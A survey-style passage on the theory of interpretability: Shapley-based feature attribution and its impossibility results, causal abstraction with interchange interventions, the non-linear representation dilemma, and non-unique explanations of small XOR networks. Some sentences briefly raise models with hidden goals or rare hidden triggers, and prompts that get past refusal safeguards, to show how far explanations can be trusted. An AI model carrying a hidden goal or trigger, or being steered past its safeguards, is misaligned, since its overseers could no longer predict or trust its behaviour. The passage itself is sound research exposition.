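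*G* is a set of simple models, usually linear ones. The neighbourhood *Z* is the distribution of changes ξ that the method makes to *x*₀, and ℓ measures the error. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and matches the slopes of *f* and *g*. Integrated Gradients also matches slopes, but it scales the whole input up from zero. Kernel SHAP switches off random subsets of the inputs and matches outputs.

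Han and colleagues use the framework to derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. An explanation can be accurate in one neighbourhood, but there is always another where its error is at least as large as the gap between *f* and the closest simple model. An explanation can therefore be called the best only for a given neighbourhood. They suggest choosing among methods by checking whether the explanation recovers the real model when that model is itself simple. On a linear model that predicted countries' life expectancy, SmoothGrad and plain gradients returned the model's weights, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients returned the weights multiplied by the input values.

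A method covered by one of these unifications may fall outside another. DeepLIFT is one of Lundberg and Lee's six methods, but Han and colleagues list it among those that do not fit their own framework.

The broadest of the frameworks also covers attribution to training examples and to parts of the network. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that three research communities had separately developed much the same techniques under different names.

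| Technique | Inputs | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one at a time | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

To find the influence of one training example, for instance, leave-one-out retraining removes it, trains the model again and compares the results. Zhang and colleagues hope that researchers in the three areas will borrow each other's methods, and the areas do share problems such as heavy computation and results that vary with the random seed. But Zhang and colleagues mainly unify technique. They only hypothesize that Han and colleagues' function approximation also describes attribution to data and components. They acknowledge the view that the three areas have different aims and may do just as well separately. They also leave to future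 research how the three kinds of score relate, such as how a pattern in the training data ends up in particular neurons.

### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

The methods share a mathematical form but still disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial.

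Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on criminal-risk records, loan applications, news articles and images. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 highest-scoring words. On the images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

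Some of this disagreement is harmless. As Han and colleagues' life-expectancy test shows, some methods report a slope and others report a slope multiplied by the input's value, so their scores can differ even when both are computed perfectly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that multiplies its two inputs, which are both 1. Integrated Gradients measures the change from a reference input that the user picks. If the reference is (0, 0), the correct scores are ½ and ½. If it is (1, 0), they are 0 and 1, because only the second input has changed.

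Sarpong and Commey's survey, which draws on 105 works, gives a good picture of where the theory stands. They sort the methods by five choices: what it means for an input to be absent, what reference to compare with, what path to follow from the reference to the input, which changes count as local, and what quantity to conserve when passing scores back through a network. They conclude that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers report their assumptions along with their scores. The uniqueness theorem still holds, but it gives unique scores only once someone has chosen *v*, and a different choice gives different scores.

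Sarpong and Commey also think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two explanations is correct, since that means asking which axioms one prefers. That seems right if we only want to divide credit fairly. But people often want the scores so they can answer a question about the model that has a right answer.

### Scores that do no better than guessing

A common question of this kind is whether raising an input would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can't be relied on to answer it. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the model's average output over some baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score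 depends only on its own function.

The difficulty is easiest to see with one input. Suppose the output is 0 when the input is at its baseline of 0, and 5 when the input is 1. A complete method has to give the input a score of 5, whether the output is still rising at 1 or peaked at 0.8 and is now falling. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can also happen with many inputs. For any local behaviour and any score, some model has both.

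They state the result in terms of a test. A user looks at the score and decides between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the input or that it falls. The test's specificity is the chance that it correctly keeps the first hypothesis, its sensitivity is the chance that it correctly switches to the second, and both refer to the worst case over all the models considered. For any such test,

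specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip scores 0.5 on each and reaches this limit without looking at the model.

The theorem assumes that the models can represent piecewise linear functions, which neural networks of reasonable size can do, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, in which case the scores do reveal its behaviour. It also concerns only the worst case, so the scores might still work on typical models. For one very simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether scoring methods could be used to predict if raising an input raised the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients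 were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did so on images.

The mistake has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. A score near zero does not necessarily mean this.

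Their alternative is to decide on the question first and then query the model directly. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model reacts to a watermark covering 10 pixels. If the output can't change faster than the input does, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a reaction more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, though, so this brute-force method wouldn't scale to a whole image.

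### An irrelevant input with a positive score

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to exact Shapley values, even on models small enough to write out in full. One of their example models has three on-off inputs. It returns the second input if the first is on, and the third if the first is off.

Suppose the inputs are on, off and on. The first input is on, so the model returns the second, which is off. These two inputs determine the answer, whatever the third is. Yet if all eight combinations of inputs are equally likely, the third input has a Shapley value of 1/8. Conversely, if all three inputs are on, the first has a Shapley value of zero, although it belongs to one of the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee the answer (the first and second together). Its contributions to different sets of inputs cancel.

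They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one such minimal set. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) makes the same case with a four-input decision tree and warns about medical and other high-stakes uses. NeurIPS rejected a related paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), whose authors recommend reading the public reviews.

The calculations are correct, but they don't show that the score of 1/8 is meaningless. To someone who knows none of the inputs, the chance that the model returns "on" is 1/2. Learning that the third input is on raises it to 3/4. The Shapley value averages over such states of partial knowledge, so it gives the third input some credit. This makes it a reasonable measure of how informative an input is, but a poor measure of what a particular decision depended on, which many users of SHAP presumably want to know.

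Huang and Marques-Silva also criticize the SHAP software. In 3,200 cases where they could compute exact Shapley values, SHAP's estimates put the inputs in exactly the right order in only 113, or 3.5%. Better estimation could fix this problem but not the earlier one.

### Repairs and narrower claims

One possible repair keeps Shapley's formula and changes *v*. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if fixing the inputs in *S* guarantees the model's answer, and 0 otherwise. When the three inputs are on, off and on, the scores become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the irrelevant input scores 0. When all three are on, the scores become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so the first input no longer scores 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) cites several later papers by the same group on better scores, including *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. Such scores are likely to be slow to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva argue from complexity theory that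 this is likely for any definition that respects relevance, even for some restricted classes of model.

Another repair is to score combinations of inputs as well as single inputs, as the Shapley–Taylor index described by Sarpong and Commey does. For pairs, it gives model A 10 for income, 20 for history and 20 for the two together, and it gives model B 20, 30 and 0. These scores distinguish the two models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary scores fail on some very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and it also has a positive result for scores assigned to groups. But the number of combinations grows quickly. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and a complete description of how *M* inputs combine takes 2^*M* − 1 numbers. Shapley values reduce these to *M*, so they discard almost everything about how the inputs interact.

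The remaining option is to claim less for these scores. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) treats an explanation as information that narrows down which function the model could be. Under weak assumptions about the model, common explanations rule out too little to be informative. They become informative if the user already has reason to think that the model is simple, or that its output changes little when the input does. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' results, since their theorem excludes linear models and the simpler methods did best on tables of data, where the trained networks may have been fairly simple. The finding is discouraging for anyone who hoped to use these scores on large neural networks, which are the models people most need help to understand.

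### From one prediction to a whole model

Even perfect scores would explain only one output at a time. Each application to the bank gets its own set of scores, and the theory has no rule for turning a million such sets into a description of the model. Some methods give each input a single score for an entire dataset. SAGE uses Shapley values to divide a model's predictive performance among its inputs. This can show that a bank's model relies heavily on income, but not how it uses income.

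The theory has one rule for combining parts. If a model's output is the sum of two smaller models' outputs, each input's Shapley value is the sum of its values in the smaller models. Neural networks are mostly not sums of this kind, because each layer works on the results of earlier layers. Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP for layered networks. It computes scores for small components and passes them backwards to the inputs, approximating the nonlinear parts of the network as linear. The user still gets only one score per input, which doesn't show what the components did.

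A deeper limitation is that Shapley values for inputs depend only on the model's outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same scores, however differently they work inside. Scoring the words in the Dallas prompt therefore can't distinguish a network that reaches the answer through Texas from one that has memorised it, provided the two agree on every prompt. Researchers usually consider this indifference to a network's internals a virtue, and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced Integrated Gradients, made it an axiom called implementation invariance.

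Attribution to components does look inside the network, and Zhang and colleagues cite gradient-based attribution work on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They also argue that no single type of attribution is sufficient, since scores for the inputs might show no reliance on a sensitive attribute while scores for the components reveal neurons that encode a bias. But component scores, like input scores, can leave out interactions. COAR, for example, estimates the effect of removing a set of components by adding up their individual scores. In the Dallas circuit, the features for Texas and the features for naming a capital both matter to the answer "Austin", but two separate scores would not show that the model uses the first to pick the state and the second to decide what to say about it.

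## Causal abstraction, a theory that matches networks to algorithms

We could describe how a model uses its features for Texas as an algorithm: find the state that contains the city, then find that state's capital. Causal abstraction is a theory of when we can say that a network runs such an algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) proposed it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability in their paper *Causal Abstraction*, published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2025. They treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models of the same process, one detailed and one simple. The algorithm explains the network if a change inside the network always has the same effect as the matching change in the algorithm.

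Causal abstraction is older than its use on neural networks. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) traces it to a 2017 paper on when two causal models are consistent. In that paper's example, experiments had seemed to show that raising total cholesterol could both increase and decrease the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol was a poor choice of variable because it combines LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently, so "raise total cholesterol" doesn't describe a single intervention. A variable in an explanation of a network can have the same problem if it combines activations with different effects.

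### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and we suspect that it adds the first two before it adds the third:

*s* = *a* + *b*

output = *s* + *c*

To test this, we need an alignment between the algorithm and the network. It assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons, with a rule for reading the variable's value from their activations. It can also leave some neurons out. Together the rules form the abstraction map τ, which translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. A second map, ω, translates interventions. If *L* is the network and *H* is the algorithm, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network when

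τ(*L* after intervention *i*) = *H* after intervention ω(*i*)

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. In words, we get the same result whether we intervene in the network and translate what happens, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the algorithm.

The usual intervention is an interchange intervention, which gives part of the network the activations it would have had on a different input. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), for which *a* + *b* is 9. We run the network on the base input again, but set the neurons for *s* to their activations from the source run. If the alignment is right, the output should be 12, because the algorithm would compute 9 + 3. An output of 15 would suggest that these neurons hold the whole sum, an output of 9 that they hold only one of *a* and *b*, and an output of 6 that they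 have no effect on the output.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output. If we try 200 swaps and the network gives the predicted answer in 180, the accuracy is 0.9. The score depends on which swaps we try. If the base and source inputs were always the same, it would be ordinary task accuracy and would not test the network's internals.

Geiger and colleagues checked one small case completely. In a task called hierarchical equality, the network receives two pairs of shapes and outputs whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Swapping both intermediate results at once requires a base input and two source inputs, which can be chosen in 531,441 ways. The network behaved as predicted in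 every case, but Geiger and colleagues had set its weights by hand so that it would.

Training rarely leaves variables in such tidy groups. Suppose our adding network has a layer with two neurons, which hold *s* + *c* and *s* − *c*, and outputs the value of the first. The neurons hold 6 and 0 on the base input, and 15 and 3 on the source input. If we replace the first neuron's base value with its source value, the output is 15. If we do the same to the second neuron instead, the output stays at 6. Neither is the 12 that the algorithm predicts, although the layer does contain *s*, as half the sum of the two neurons. If we change *s* from 3 to 9 and keep *c* at 3, the neurons move to 12 and 6, and the output is 12.

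Distributed alignment search looks for such directions automatically.

1. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many dimensions to give the variable.
2. The program runs the base and source inputs and rotates both sets of activations with a matrix *Q*.
3. It copies the chosen dimensions from the source to the base, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish its computation.
4. It adjusts *Q* to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction, and repeats this over many pairs of inputs.

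The network's weights stay fixed during the search. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, the search found a rotation under which the algorithm fitted, even though there was no sign of the algorithm in the weights.

The theory also has a rule for moving between levels of detail. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment amounts to three operations: dropping some variables, merging others, and merging values. One of their examples is a tiny network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It computes

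*y*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *y*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), *y*₃ = *x*₁ + *x*₂

and outputs half the total. For 5 and 3, the three values are 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5. We can drop *y*₃, merge *y*₁ and *y*₂ into one variable, and merge its many possible values into two, for whether the first number is larger. What remains is a simple algorithm: if the first number is larger, return it, and otherwise return the second. An abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction of the original network, so explanations at different levels can be stacked. This is more than Shapley values offered, but it doesn't tell us how to join an algorithm for adding numbers to an algorithm for naming capitals when the two share parts of a network.

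### Existing methods in the language of abstraction

Geiger and colleagues argue that many interpretability methods are special cases of this theory. Activation patching, path patching, causal tracing, concept erasure and activation steering change activations and record the effect on the output. Circuit analysis, causal scrubbing, differential binary masking and causal mediation analysis find or test the parts of a network that do a particular job. Distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders rewrite the activations in terms of new variables. Geiger and colleagues also connect the theory to LIME and Integrated Gradients. Each method corresponds to a claim that some high-level model, often a very small one, abstracts the network.

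| Method | What the researcher does | High-level model |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Fits a simple model to outputs near one input | Input → output |
| Causal mediation analysis | Measures how much of an input's effect passes through a component | Input → component → output |
| Concept erasure | Removes information about a concept from the activations | Input and an on/off switch → output |
| Circuit analysis | Disables every connection outside a proposed circuit | Input and an on/off switch → output |

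In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another. Geiger and colleagues treat activation patching as another name for an interchange intervention. To describe a patching experiment as a causal abstraction, we treat the patched component as one variable and drop everything else between the input and the output. If the component carries the whole effect of changing the input, the chain from input to component to output is a correct abstraction for that change. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku has much the same form. Dallas is the base input, Oakland is the source input, and the swapped variable is the state. The two-step algorithm predicts "Sacramento", and the model gave that answer. Interchange intervention accuracy would average the results of many such swaps with other cities.

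A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that turns activations into features and a decoder that turns features back into activations. If the decoder recovered the activations perfectly, the two together would provide a reversible translation of the network into new variables. Researchers could then swap features as they swap neurons, and test whether an algorithm fits the translated network. In practice, the reconstruction always has some error, so the translation is only approximate. The features are also unlabeled, so researchers still have to work out which ones, if any, correspond to a variable in an algorithm.

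Translating the methods into causal abstraction shows how much each one can establish. The high-level model for concept erasure has no variable for the concept, only one for whether it has been removed, so erasure can show that a network uses a concept but not how. Geiger and colleagues also give a general recipe for measuring faithfulness. The researcher chooses a measure of similarity between states, a distribution over interventions, and a way of summarising the results. Interchange intervention accuracy is one combination of these choices. Specifying them lets researchers at least see which choices differ between two scores.

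Zhang, who is sympathetic to the theory, considers it incomplete because it mostly concerns equivalence between models and mainly formalises existing methods. The theory also lacks a uniqueness theorem like the one for Shapley values. More than one algorithm can pass the test for the same network, as researchers later found by enumerating explanations of tiny networks that compute XOR.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

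A rotation is only one kind of reversible translation. Geiger and colleagues deliberately allowed others, since the linear representation hypothesis might be false and they didn't want their theory to depend on it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed what this freedom costs. They proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, given five assumptions:

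- there are at most countably many inputs, which is true of text;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so each layer keeps all the information about the input;
- in every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output;
- the network is large enough, and ordered in the right way, to fit the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Some of these assumptions may fail in particular cases, but none is unreasonable. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for randomly initialised transformers, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow to produce every word, but in practice models seem able to produce them all.

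Our adding network shows roughly why the theorem is true. Suppose it really adds *b* and *c* first, and never computes *a* + *b*. Each layer still contains the whole input, so a complicated enough translation can compute *a* + *b* and present it as a variable. When we swap that variable, the translation has to turn the result back into activations. It can use any activations that make the network output 12, and the third assumption guarantees that some exist. The swap then succeeds every time, but we credit the network with a computation that the translation did.

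The theorem guarantees that such a translation exists, but not that one can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn translations of increasing power, from single neurons through rotations to reversible neural networks. On hierarchical equality, rotations fitted the expected algorithm well in the first layers of a small network and much worse in the third. With non-linear translations, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly in every layer, and the difference that had seemed to show where the network keeps its intermediate results disappeared. Accuracy was over 80% even in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. For one algorithm, which copied the first input before computing the answer, accuracy stayed near 50% under every kind of translation. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small for it.

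They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the much-studied task of naming which of two people receives something. The candidate algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and then picks the first or the second. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet a non-linear translation aligned the algorithm with models of every size. Interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even with randomly initialised models, which could not do the task and so were not running an algorithm for it.

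The test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the accuracy was low. So the translations had probably learned something about particular names, which a stricter test would have revealed. The experiment is therefore less alarming than the figure of 100% suggests, but it still shows that a perfect score on held-out examples can be worthless.

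Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear translations may miss variables that a network uses but stores non-linearly, yet if they allow any translation, every algorithm passes. Between these extremes, they have to balance the translation's complexity against its accuracy, and nobody has a principled way to do this. Researchers who used probes met the same difficulty years earlier, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. They proposed several remedies, such as penalising complicated probes, but never settled on one.

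Some evidence favours linear translations. The largest Pythia model began to learn the names task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear translation fitted the model almost perfectly both before and after then, while the linear translation's score roughly followed the model's own improvement. Simpler non-linear translations also began to work as training went on. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively persuasive but could not say formally why it should count as evidence. The linear translation sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so it too may have been performing part of the task itself.

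### Which translations to permit

Geiger and Icard, two of the theory's originators, replied with the philosopher Jacqueline Harding in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They accept the theorem and compare it to an old puzzle in philosophy. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a computation only means that a system's states can be paired with the computation's states, then almost any physical object runs almost any computation. David Chalmers and others answered that the pairing must also respect the causes and effects among the system's parts. The theorem is a stronger version of the puzzle because its alignments do respect cause and effect in the sense the theory requires.

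They illustrate the difficulty with a circuit that computes hierarchical equality using two intermediate variables: whether the first pair matches, and the final answer. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but we can deduce this from the other two. If the first pair matches and the answer is "alike", for example, the second pair must match. A reversible translation can therefore replace the final answer with the missing comparison, and the circuit then exactly fits an algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. Few people would say that the circuit works this way. We can intervene on one of the algorithm's comparisons by setting a single value, but the same intervention on the circuit might require rewriting what several of its parts compute.

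Geiger, Harding and Icard still hold that the circuit implements the algorithm, relative to a class of permitted translations that includes this one. They defend this weak notion of implementation because it guarantees control. Anyone with the translation can manipulate the circuit as if it ran the algorithm and get the predicted results. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. We usually want an explanation to help predict what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after more training, and an artificial translation is unlikely to help with either.

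The same standard applies to claims about what a network represents. Such a claim has three conditions: some part of the network carries information about a property, the network uses that information for its task, and the part can be wrong about the property. The third condition can conflict with the goal of perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Suppose a network treats two different shapes as the same and gives the wrong answer. We could say that it misrepresented the shapes, and accept a simple algorithm that fits slightly less than perfectly. Or we could write a more complicated algorithm that includes the mistake and fits exactly, but then the network's answer would no longer count as an error. The simpler algorithm may well be the better explanation, even though its accuracy is lower.

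They cite evidence on both sides of the question of linear maps. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them non-linearly, with a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. But they knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had found a causal variable stored non-linearly. They also cite research in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira. A theory of interpretability ought to provide such advance predictions, but these covered only variants of a task that researchers had already analysed.

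Geiger, Harding and Icard seem to overstate one point in their reply when they write that Sutter and colleagues struggled to find the translations and could not learn them even with multi-layered reversible networks. That fits the results for the algorithm that copies the first input, but such networks did very well on the other algorithms. The experiment with unfamiliar names still supports their main argument, which doesn't depend on this point. Both groups agree that a translation should work on inputs unlike those used to find it. But Geiger, Harding and Icard give no general rule for which translations to permit, and they expect the right restriction to vary between kinds of system and task. A researcher would have to choose a class of translations, test how well the result generalises, and decide how different the test inputs must be from the original ones.

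### Diagnosing imperfect scores

Most alignments score between chance and perfection, and a middling score is hard to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the inputs on which an explanation works. They draw a graph with a point for every input that the model answers correctly, and link two inputs if swapping activations between them gives the predicted result in both directions. Then they search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links are present. To check that the grouping isn't an accident of the sample, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

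They tried this on a small language model, GPT-2, which they had trained to evaluate the formula

*o*₅ = (*o*₁ and *o*₂) or *o*₃

The model was right 99.7% of the time. Li and colleagues began with a deliberately crude hypothesis that contained only the final answer, *o*₅. Distributed alignment search found an early position in the network where this variable scored about 0.78. In the inputs where swaps worked, "*o*₁ and *o*₂" was nearly always false, so the answer depended on *o*₃ alone, while in the remaining inputs it was nearly always true. The activations at that position apparently represented only part of the formula, so Li and colleagues added a variable for "*o*₁ and *o*₂", repeated the procedure, and recovered the rest of the structure.

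This improves on a single score because it turns a failed explanation into evidence for a better one. It also makes the limits of an explanation part of the result, which addresses a problem Rai and colleagues found with circuits: they often covered fewer inputs than their discoverers assumed. The example is easy, though, because the researchers had written the formula themselves and could readily see what the groups had in common.

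In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores can be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They assembled ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations, including gas particles and the gas laws, a population of predators and prey and the equations that describe it, the transistors of an old processor and the instructions it executes, and a small transformer compiled from a known program. For each system they also made explanations that were wrong in some specific way, then tested which of more than thirty metrics separated these from the accepted ones. Metrics based on matching outputs, statistics or information did poorly, and those based on interventions did best.

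Interchange intervention accuracy was not good enough, however. In six further experiments with carefully planted errors, it caught only two. One reason is that it checks only the final output, so an explanation can be wrong about an intermediate variable and still pass. It also takes for granted that the neurons an explanation leaves out don't matter. Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the causal abstraction error:

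error = average of *D*(prediction of the explanation, translated result from the system)

where *D* measures the difference and the average runs over many interventions. The comparison can include intermediate variables, and some of the interventions add noise to the parts that the explanation leaves out. If the noise changes the result, the error goes up. This measure caught all six planted errors, and for most systems about 30 interventions were enough to expose a bad explanation. The added noise has a cost, since in one experiment it also raised the error of the correct explanation and made the two harder to separate.

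In the compiled transformer, the number of interventions needed to find an error was inversely proportional to how often the explanation failed, and did not depend on the size of the network. This is encouraging for work on large models, except when the behaviour of interest is rare. If an explanation fails on one input in a thousand, a tester who picks inputs at random needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. A hidden trigger could be far rarer, and finding it this way would take many more inputs.

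The new measure also does not resolve the dilemma over non-linear maps. Méloux and colleagues built all their alignments by hand, and they acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived alignment could still pass. Their measure evaluates an explanation together with its alignment, but it does not produce either one.

### Small tasks with a known algorithm

Researchers have explained only small behaviours in this way, mainly comparing pairs of shapes, choosing between two names and evaluating a logical formula. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and game playing, each of which isolates a few variables in one kind of task. The largest model that Zhang discusses is Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters. Researchers studied it with a faster version of distributed alignment search that learns how many dimensions each variable needs. Alpaca had to say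 whether a price lay between two bounds, and the variables were simple yes-or-no conditions. The alignment held when researchers changed the inputs and the surrounding text, which is a good result for a model of that size, but it covers a tiny part of what the model can do.

The theory is not limited to small tasks. An algorithm for everything a model does would count as a whole-model explanation if it passed the same test, but a person has to propose the algorithm. Distributed alignment search finds where a variable might be stored once someone has specified the variable. Li and colleagues' method improves a hypothesis, but it needs one to start from and someone to recognise what a group of inputs has in common. Psychologists had already suggested an algorithm for hierarchical equality, and one for finding the capital of Texas is easy to guess. Nobody has a candidate algorithm for everything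 that Claude 3.5 Haiku does, so there are no predictions to compare with the results of a swap.

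## Tests on small networks of whether an explanation is unique and provable

When a network is very small, researchers can test every candidate algorithm instead of guessing one. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues did this with small networks that compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, to see how many explanations would pass the usual tests. For a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, tens of thousands passed.

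### Many explanations of one XOR network

An explanation of this kind identifies the algorithm the network runs and where in the network it runs. Researchers can start with either the algorithm or its location.

In most work on circuits, researchers first look for a part of the network that produces the behaviour by itself, then work out what that part computes. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. For example, a neuron that is active unless both inputs are 0 computes "*a* or *b*" if we take high activation to mean "true". If we take low activation to mean "true", it computes "neither *a* nor *b*", and the neurons that use its output have to be interpreted as different logic gates too.

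Causal abstraction starts with a proposed algorithm, then looks for a way to map it onto the network. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". For two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 mappings onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. A perfect score therefore didn't establish which algorithm the network ran, or where.

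Wider networks had more explanations. Networks trained on several tasks had fewer, presumably because each neuron then played a part in more tasks and fewer descriptions fitted all of them. That is mildly encouraging for large models, which do many things at once, but they are also far wider. The search still found 3,209 circuits in part of a network that classified handwritten digits.

Some of these explanations are compatible. The two readings of the neuron above differ only in notation, and a network can contain several routes to one answer, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" both through Texas and directly from Dallas. But many of the circuits are incompatible, even among those that are both faithful and minimal, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025).

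### Whether an explanation has to be unique

On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps us predict and control the network, and it doesn't matter if other explanations work equally well. Someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's output could use any of the 45,500 interpretations, since they all predict the same output for each of the four possible inputs.

This is convincing for XOR, but less so for a language model, because nobody can check all of its inputs. Two explanations may fit every prompt that researchers have tried and give different predictions for the next one. If one of them includes a hidden goal and the other doesn't, it matters which is correct. The XOR explanations also all serve the same purpose, so it doesn't help much that different purposes may call for different explanations.

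It might be enough for the explanations that survive testing to agree on whatever we want to know, which is a weaker requirement than uniqueness. To apply it, researchers need a way to identify which explanations are consistent with the evidence.

*Dead Salmons* proposes treating explanations as statistical inferences. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Similarly, a simple probe could detect sentiment in the activations of a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing about sentiment. In an experiment with 300 sentences from film reviews, the probe predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative better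 than chance.

The simplest safeguard is to run the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. If the real network's result beats those of all 20 randomised versions, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/21, or just under 5%. The test requires no retraining, so it is practical for large models. It rules out findings that a random network would also produce, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that both pass.

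For that, the proposal requires researchers to state three things: the questions an explanation should answer (μ), the explanations they will consider (*E*), and how they measure errors (*D*). The error of an explanation *e* is then

*L*(*e*) = average of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*), over questions *q* drawn from μ

A question here might be what the network would output if we set a certain neuron to zero. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in *E* has the lowest error, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − *L* when the questions are about swaps.

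Several explanations can fit a network equally well because *E* is too broad. Researchers can then narrow *E*, for example by allowing only simple probes. The theorem that any algorithm fits any network when translations are unrestricted is an extreme case. Explanations can also tie because the network has redundant routes, and researchers then need more varied interventions to tell the routes apart. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't always break a tie, because two explanations may be mirror images of each other and equally simple.

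This is a sensible way to report results, and it would make studies much easier to compare. Researchers could still choose μ and *E* to favour the explanation they like, as *Dead Salmons* acknowledges, but readers would at least be able to see the choice. The method also leaves open the hard question of which tasks are identifiable in a large model.

### Matching claims to evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues approach the same problem by asking what kind of evidence each claim needs. Like Karimi, they distinguish between questions that require observations, those that require interventions and those that require counterfactuals. Suppose we find that changing certain activations makes a model refuse harmful requests more often. This result applies to the prompts we tested, and may not hold for new ways of getting round the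 model's safeguards. If a prompt got past the safeguards, we can also ask the counterfactual question of what change to the activations would have made the model refuse it. The answer need not apply to other prompts.

Researchers often make claims that require a stronger kind of evidence than they have. For example, a sparse autoencoder finds a set of features that reconstruct the activations well. This observation doesn't show that the features are the model's own concepts, or that no other set would do equally well.

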